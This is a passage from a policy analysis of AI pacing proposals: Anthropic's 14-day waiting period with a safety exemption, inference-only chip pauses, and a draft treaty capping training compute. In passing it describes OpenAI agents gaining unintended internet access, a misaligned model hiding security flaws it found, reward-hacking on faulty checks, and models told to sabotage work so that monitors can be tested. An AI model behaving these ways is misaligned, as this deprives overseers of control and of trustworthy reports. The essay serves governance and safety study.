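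### Whether alignment can keep up

Pachocki wants a limit soon because AI progress in mathematics came suddenly. OpenAI had tested its models on open problems for more than a year, and after it moved to a model at about 0.76, solutions began to arrive one after another. He thinks pretraining research could change just as suddenly, perhaps as soon as 2027, because researchers in the field have often missed simple ideas for years. He also expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but not fast enough for developers to safely accelerate pretraining research as much as AI would allow.

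The evidence for such an acceleration is still limited. OpenAI's chart shows log-perplexity falling steeply in 2026, but Pachocki attributes most of this to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Pachocki also acknowledges that new pretraining methods need experiments. Experiments require time and computing power that a mathematical proof does not.

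His view of alignment seems right to me even if the acceleration is slower than he fears. An AI working on pretraining has an excellent score to improve, log-perplexity. In Carlsmith's terms, this is "number-go-up" work. Alignment research has good scores for some known failures, but it has no good score for whether a more capable model will be safe.

Monitoring is somewhere in between. Researchers can instruct a model to sabotage its work and count how often a monitor notices, so AI agents could probably help a lot in building the successor that Pachocki wants. The count would be less reliable for a model that misbehaves without instructions and knows that someone is testing the monitor.

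## Anthropic's waiting period for new models, with safety work exempt

On 30 November 2026, the day Altman and Brockman published their principles, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build more capable ones. Safety researchers can use the model from the start, so Anthropic has adopted a research exemption, though from a short delay rather than a halt.

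### Pacing without pausing

Amodei announced the rule on his website, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He had proposed three steps in his September essay, not necessarily in strict order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators such as METR roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check whether it kept its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where such agreements are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step.

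The November essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and capability thresholds. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the law would block the training or deployment of models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. This would be much like the halt triggered by OpenAI's Critical level, but with the force of law.

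Amodei nevertheless calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The worry about authoritarian states applies only to a unilateral pause, while the other two reasons would also count against a worldwide one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. thezvi also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or would notice if it couldn't.

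ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it, which partly answers the worry that China would catch up. It puts Chinese developers 6 to 7 months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies closely, so a slower leader would give them less to follow. This supports pacing better than it supports an open-ended pause, which could eventually use up any lead. It is also unclear how much of a lead would be enough. Nobody Qian asked in Washington had a clear answer, according to *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

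### The 14 days and the proposed law

Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors, and those build theirs, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. Companies already use AI for simpler parts of the work, such as writing code to filter training data, so a law needs to set a limit somewhere between the two. He suggests a waiting period during which people can study a model before it helps build the next one.

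| | Anthropic's own rule | The proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days after training | perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |
| Who must wait | Anthropic | companies at or near the frontier |
| Which models | each one that "advances the frontier of capabilities" | those with "significantly greater capabilities" |
| What they may not do | research aimed at making future models more capable | enhance the capabilities of future frontier models |
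| Who can lengthen it | Anthropic | a qualified agency, which could increase it substantially |

Amodei calls the 14-day delay an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that it could get longer over time.

Neither description of the models covered specifies a benchmark or a margin. "The frontier" could mean the best model in the industry or the company's own best. If it means the industry's best, a company slightly behind its rivals could start using every new model immediately. The word "significantly" leaves another gap, because a developer could avoid the wait by making a series of small improvements, none significant alone. Comparing each new model with the best one that has already finished its waiting period would close both gaps, though someone would still have to choose the benchmark.

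### Using a model before anyone knows it well

The exemption works only if people can control a new model well enough to use it for safety work from its first day. When researchers work with a predecessor under a halt, they keep the newest model out of use. Anthropic's rule does nearly the opposite, since it allows safety work with the newest model, which people have studied least, while capabilities research continues with older models.

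The danger from a new model depends more on what it can access than on whether its project is called safety work, and some safety work gives a model a great deal of access. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which Amodei considers typical of what AI now finds across the industry. Because the rule exempts safety work, a new model could join that search immediately. A misaligned model would learn where the company's defences are weak and could leave some flaws unreported. If it spent the same two weeks speeding up arithmetic on chips, it would learn much less about those weaknesses.

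Still, a ban on all use would be worse, because people have to run a model to find out whether it is safe. They can start with small jobs in a closed environment and check the results. Amodei's proposed law would require a company to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before it deploys a new model internally. The exemption is much easier to defend if that assessment comes first, but the 14-day rule as worded doesn't require one.

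### Research with two purposes

The exemption also depends on people being able to separate safety work from capabilities work. This is fairly easy for monitoring and for protecting a model's weights from theft, since neither does much to make the next model smarter, but work on training is harder to classify.

Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its reinforcement learning environments to better align its models. Suppose one environment contains 1,000 programming tasks, and a program can pass the automatic checks on 200 of them without solving the problem. A model trained on those 200 tasks may learn to cheat, so researchers ask a new model to find and repair the faulty checks.

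The next model will then train on 200 tasks that reward only real skill and no longer reward cheating. This is clearly a gain for alignment, but it will probably also make the model a better programmer. Because Anthropic's rule bars research "aimed at" improving capabilities, researchers could make these repairs on the first day of the waiting period. A rule based on effects would forbid them. The repairs are a small example of Belrose's worry about research exemptions.

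It is hard to say how much safety work is like this, but it matters. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how a company might divide its computing power. Gan finds that committing a fixed share to safety before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless that research also advances capabilities.

Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Amodei's essay allows for an evaluator to judge whether a project qualifies, but doesn't say that anyone will check that the 14-day wait is observed or record which jobs used the new model. A record would catch plain cheating, but it wouldn't settle the case of the repaired tasks, where everyone could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the work counts as safety work.

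One remedy would be to let researchers use the new model immediately to repair the tasks and test them on small models, but not train a frontier model on the repaired tasks until the waiting period ended. Because the waiting period is so short, the delay would matter little. But people could still learn something useful about capabilities along the way.

The rival proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would limit the share of computing power that companies spend on capabilities research, so auditors would also have to separate capabilities research from other research. A few misclassified jobs would only slightly weaken that limit, but a single misclassified job during a waiting period might be enough to pass a new model's best idea on to its successor.

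### A delay compared with a halt

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, distinguish a lag, under which developers must use models of at least a certain age for AI research, from a freeze, under which they may not use any model above a chosen capability level. Anthropic's rule is a lag. Nobody has to work out where the control limit C is, and under-elicitation does less harm, because once a model counts as new, its waiting period doesn't depend on its scores.

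For the same reason, the wait ends whether or not the model proves controllable. OpenAI's monitoring took 54 days to flag its agents' unintended internet access. A 14-day wait would have ended long before that, and a 60-day wait only just after it. METR's study of how fast Anthropic was advancing took 78 days, according to the dates in Tech Trenches. But OpenAI's September pause found serious flaws in only 11 days. Two weeks is long enough to find some problems but probably not to be confident that few remain.

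An agency with the power to extend the wait could correct for this, but it would then have to judge whether a model was controllable, which a fixed delay makes unnecessary.

While the wait lasts, safety researchers have a better assistant than capabilities researchers do. If time horizons double every four months, as in the earlier example of overshoot, they grow by about 8% in 14 days and by 41% to 67% in 60 to 90 days. The longer wait might also exceed the gap between models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. If it finishes training new models at similar intervals, capabilities researchers would always be at least one model behind. But the rule only lets safety researchers use the newest model, without giving them more staff or computing power.

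In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project projects that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up as AI takes over more of the research, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of wide ranges, and the figures for the longer wait generously assume that it would apply to every incremental improvement from January 2027. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research would gain about a year. elifland and romeo would ideally combine the cap with a waiting period, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect over the long term.

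### The six-week delay of pretraining

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the delay is meant to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. He says that no incident prompted it and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. According to Mathur, the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others. It is also assessing how major new algorithms affect safety and monitorability before using them in training.

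Amodei calls the six-week postponement substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both could be right, because a company that trains a model late can lose ground to its rivals even while its researchers keep making the discoveries that the model will eventually use.

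Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. Unlike the 14-day wait, this postponement depends on a condition and not just a date. That makes it closer to a halt, but Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough.

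### Critics on both sides

The mathematician Olle Häggström is among the critics who think the measures are far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if humanity is six generations of Claude away from losing control, a 14-day wait for each generation adds 84 days. This figure overstates the delay because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits. He objects most to Amodei's unwillingness to adopt the longer wait alone. Häggström argues that if a company is on course to destroy the world, it should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

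thezvi agrees with several of Amodei's principles but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He worries that companies could game the risk reports and that mandatory tests would have no teeth. He also thinks the promise to evaluators has already slipped, because companies have intellectual property to protect and are not giving them the full access of an employee.

Amodei responds to the charge of weakness by calling the 14 days a "first small step" and saying that a law should require more. He writes that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. That is a fair reply about the law, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't wait 30 days on its own, when it had judged that it could postpone pretraining for six weeks.

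Other critics are more worried about the regulator than the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the view of Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that Amodei has thought hard about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the leading companies to write the rules to suit themselves. Tech Trenches adds that a company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs as Anthropic with a fraction of the money. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are open to pacing if automated research crosses a danger threshold, but they warn against creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse.

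Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow a well-defined administrative process, so that it isn't arbitrary or secret. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress, which leaked in October, set stricter conditions for a halt. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could seek one, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that a model posed an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Requiring a court's approval would make the power harder to abuse, but it would also take time, and the overshoot would grow if training continued while the judge considered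 the case.

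## Global training halts that keep existing models in use

Under a waiting period, companies keep training stronger models. Two proposals for an international halt would stop that training everywhere for years but let people keep using existing models. Developers could stop building more powerful models tomorrow while researchers kept studying today's, though Rodriguez (2026) notes that many people hear "slow down AI" and imagine someone shutting down ChatGPT. During a halt, existing models would supply all the AI labour for alignment research, so it matters which models they are and what researchers may do with them.

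### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on building a pause into computer chips. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that such a pause could last a decade or more in their op-ed *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (also published in English in Mint).

A global training halt that keeps existing models in use relies on the difference between running a model and training one. To run a model (inference), a chip passes data through a network whose weights stay fixed. To train it, the chip must also work out how each weight contributed to the model's errors and then change the weights.

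1. Factories stop making chips that can train frontier models.
2. They make inference-only chips instead, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones.
3. Governments register the older chips and check that nobody is training on them.
4. As the new chips become plentiful, owners retire the old ones.

Some of the new chips could have a single model's weights built into their circuits. Such chips already exist but aren't very attractive to buyers while better models keep appearing, a problem that a pause would solve.

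In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Holliday says the chips could run only approved models that had passed "some safety standards". The op-ed doesn't specify the standards or who would apply them.

Approval could be very useful for hitting the window because regulators could test every finished model and choose among them, whereas a halt trigger requires them to choose T before they know what the next model can do. If GPT-6.2 Astra proved too hard to monitor, they could approve an earlier Astra or Claude Opus 4.8. Under-elicitation would still be a problem, but no model would be improving while they decided.

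A model has to be much safer to sell to millions of customers than to use in a closed laboratory. If regulators kept only one list of approved models, researchers would be limited to those safe enough for the public. A second list for closed research would let them use stronger models.

### Alignment research without training

A lot of alignment research involves changing a model's weights to see what happens. Inference-only chips would affect some experiments much more than others.

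| What researchers want to do | With inference-only chips |
|---|---|
| Test a model's behaviour, or tell it to attempt sabotage and see whether monitors notice | Possible |
| Have agents review papers, write code and propose experiments | Possible, but the agents couldn't try out ideas that involve training |
| Study a model's internal activity | Partly possible, if the chip gives access to it; some methods need the same calculations as training |
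| Train a model to stop flattering or deceiving people | Ruled out |
| Use a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one | Ruled out |
| Train a hidden goal into a model and see whether auditors find it | Ruled out, though a prompt can imitate some of it |
| Check whether good behaviour survives further training | Ruled out |

A training halt would set back AI control research the least. Redwood Research tested safeguards around GPT-4 by having it try to hide flaws in code, which didn't require changing the model. Researchers could therefore keep raising C during the halt.

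Alignment research would suffer far more. The agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues succeeded by training a small model, checking its score and trying again. Without training, they could still have ideas but couldn't test them. Inference-only hardware therefore raises U, and a model that is useful today could fall below it without becoming less capable.

Flaws would also be harder to fix. If researchers found one in a model whose weights were built into the chip, its developer could add monitors or filters but would need new chips to correct the model itself.

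The op-ed's remedy is "scientific preserves" under international governance, where researchers could use training-capable chips for "declared, transparent research workloads". Researchers would presumably have to describe each job beforehand and let other countries inspect it. Eichengreen and colleagues say only that preserves could be possible with adequate cooperation. They don't specify a preserve's size or limit its use to safety research.

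A preserve could be small and still allow the experiments in the table. The 50 agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues would have needed only about 50 chips even if they had all trained at once. According to Fithian in the Nautilus interview, training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. A preserve with a few thousand chips could therefore support a lot of alignment research but would be poorly suited to building Astra's successor. Retraining the largest models would take more chips than Chen's experiment did, and the models' developers would have to let the preserve use the weights.

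It is harder to control what people learn from the research, because an experiment that repairs a faulty training task can also show how to train a model that programs better. The same problem arises under Anthropic's waiting period. Transparency would make it difficult to disguise capabilities research, but it would also let every participating country see the results.

### The draft treaty

A year earlier, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team had drafted a treaty that would limit training directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) measures a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The team stresses that the figures are best guesses.

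| Limit | What it means |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may use more than this to train a model |
| 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may use more than this for further training of an existing model |
| 10²² FLOP | Larger runs need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
| 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent | Larger clusters must be in declared facilities that inspectors monitor |

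Sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025. The team estimates that these chips could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

The top limit is lower than the amount of compute developers had already used to train some models. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of that year. People could keep using these models. Many of their weights are public, so Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using them but feasible to prevent large modifications.

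The treaty also restricts research, because better methods would let people build stronger models within the same limits. The restrictions cover work on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. A technical body would either ban a restricted topic or allow it under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

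Small alignment experiments would fare much better under this treaty than with inference-only chips. Half an hour on one H100 at full speed uses at most 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a five-thousandth of the 10²² FLOP at which inspectors become involved. Work on large models could also stay below that level. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter (weight) per token, so 10²² FLOP covers about 1.7 billion tokens for a model with a trillion parameters. Claude Sonnet 5's best data for improving Opus 4.8 had about 2,400 examples, which would reach 1.7 billion tokens only if each were around 700,000 tokens long.

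Researchers might have more trouble with the ban on certain topics. A successor to reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, might count as a forbidden improvement in training. Large runs using a new technique would also have to wait until the technical body had added it to its list. The body could make exceptions for safety evaluations and other work it considered safe, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, but the United States and China could each veto any exception.

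### Where each halt would freeze capability

Neither U nor C corresponds to a fixed number of FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training, so their treaty would limit computing power instead. Rodriguez compares this to limiting a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve after one year what takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, and after three years what takes 27 × 10²⁴, unless the research restrictions slowed progress.

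The treaty's limit applies only to new models, and researchers would want to work with the best existing one. The model available to them therefore depends mainly on when the treaty takes effect. If it had taken effect in November 2025, it would have stopped development before Opus 4.8 existed. If it took effect now, researchers would have models like GPT-6.2 Astra, which are good enough for clearly scored alignment work but harder for monitors to catch when they misbehave.

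The treaty was designed for weaker models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running the existing models didn't obviously help much in creating superintelligence. They warn that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments will have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled, mostly because of AI, suggests that this point is close or already past. Inspectors would then have to check what AI agents were working on, which is much harder than checking that nobody is training a large model.

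A halt could also come later and at a higher capability level. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and start again in 2040. Safety researchers would have far more capable AI help during those five years, but Rogero thinks an AI could rebel at about that capability level.

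AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours letting companies advance when they have a strong safety case, partly because this would give researchers more time with capable AIs. It concedes that this approach relies on subjective judgements of risk, which makes it more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. A fixed freeze is easier to apply, but governments would have to renegotiate it to raise the limit when safeguards improve.

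### Accepting slower research

Scher and colleagues accept weaker research assistants because they consider relying on AI to solve alignment "an irresponsible gamble". Early human-level AIs might be unable to solve alignment quickly, and more capable ones would be more likely to cause a catastrophe. Researchers would also need good reason to believe either that the AIs were aligned or that they could get useful work from misaligned ones.

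They would rather give people time, possibly decades. Before lifting the restrictions, governments might require alignment researchers to have a record of solving problems over several years. But researchers would build that record on models no stronger than today's, and Yudkowsky doubts that such results will carry over to dangerous AI. The team also suggests requiring an internationally monitored development project before the restrictions are lifted. Such a project might allow smaller steps, but someone would still have to take the first step beyond today's models.

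A training halt that keeps today's models in use may have a modest economic cost at first. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026) that a pause would not cause "a material slowdown" in AI companies' growth, since they could go on serving customers. Over ten years the loss would presumably be much larger. Eichengreen and colleagues answer that slowing AI is the purpose of the pause, but they worry that developers of existing frontier models could become monopolists unless regulators stop them.

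### How long a freeze could last

Both plans depend on finding chips that companies have already bought. Fithian thinks this is feasible because expensive equipment leaves sales and tax records. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that existing chips are much harder to track than new ones, which come from a few factories.

Cheating also gets easier the longer a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that computing power keeps growing even when everyone complies, so a secret project could catch up with the most advanced existing models sooner. The hardwired pause reduces this danger by ending production of chips that can be used for training. The treaty lets production continue under monitoring, though its governing council could cap it.

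Better training methods could help a cheat even more. If Astra took 100,000 chips and training became three times as efficient each year, a secret project could match it in the same time with about 400 chips after five years and two after ten. If efficiency grew 1.5 times a year instead, the project would need about 1,700 chips after ten years. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the pause depends on these gains. A shortage of training chips should slow the gains, since new methods need experiments, but the op-ed doesn't propose banning the research itself.

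The frozen models could speed up that research, as Dickens feared. Freezing models at a more useful level may therefore shorten the freeze, unless someone monitors how people use them.

Critics doubt that a treaty would hold. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that there were five recognised nuclear powers when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified and that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since. It argues that American protection did more than the treaty to limit their spread. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some countries got the bomb anyway, and they regard even one superintelligence as comparable to a nuclear war. Their plan therefore backs inspections with sanctions and, if sanctions fail, with disrupting a violator's project.
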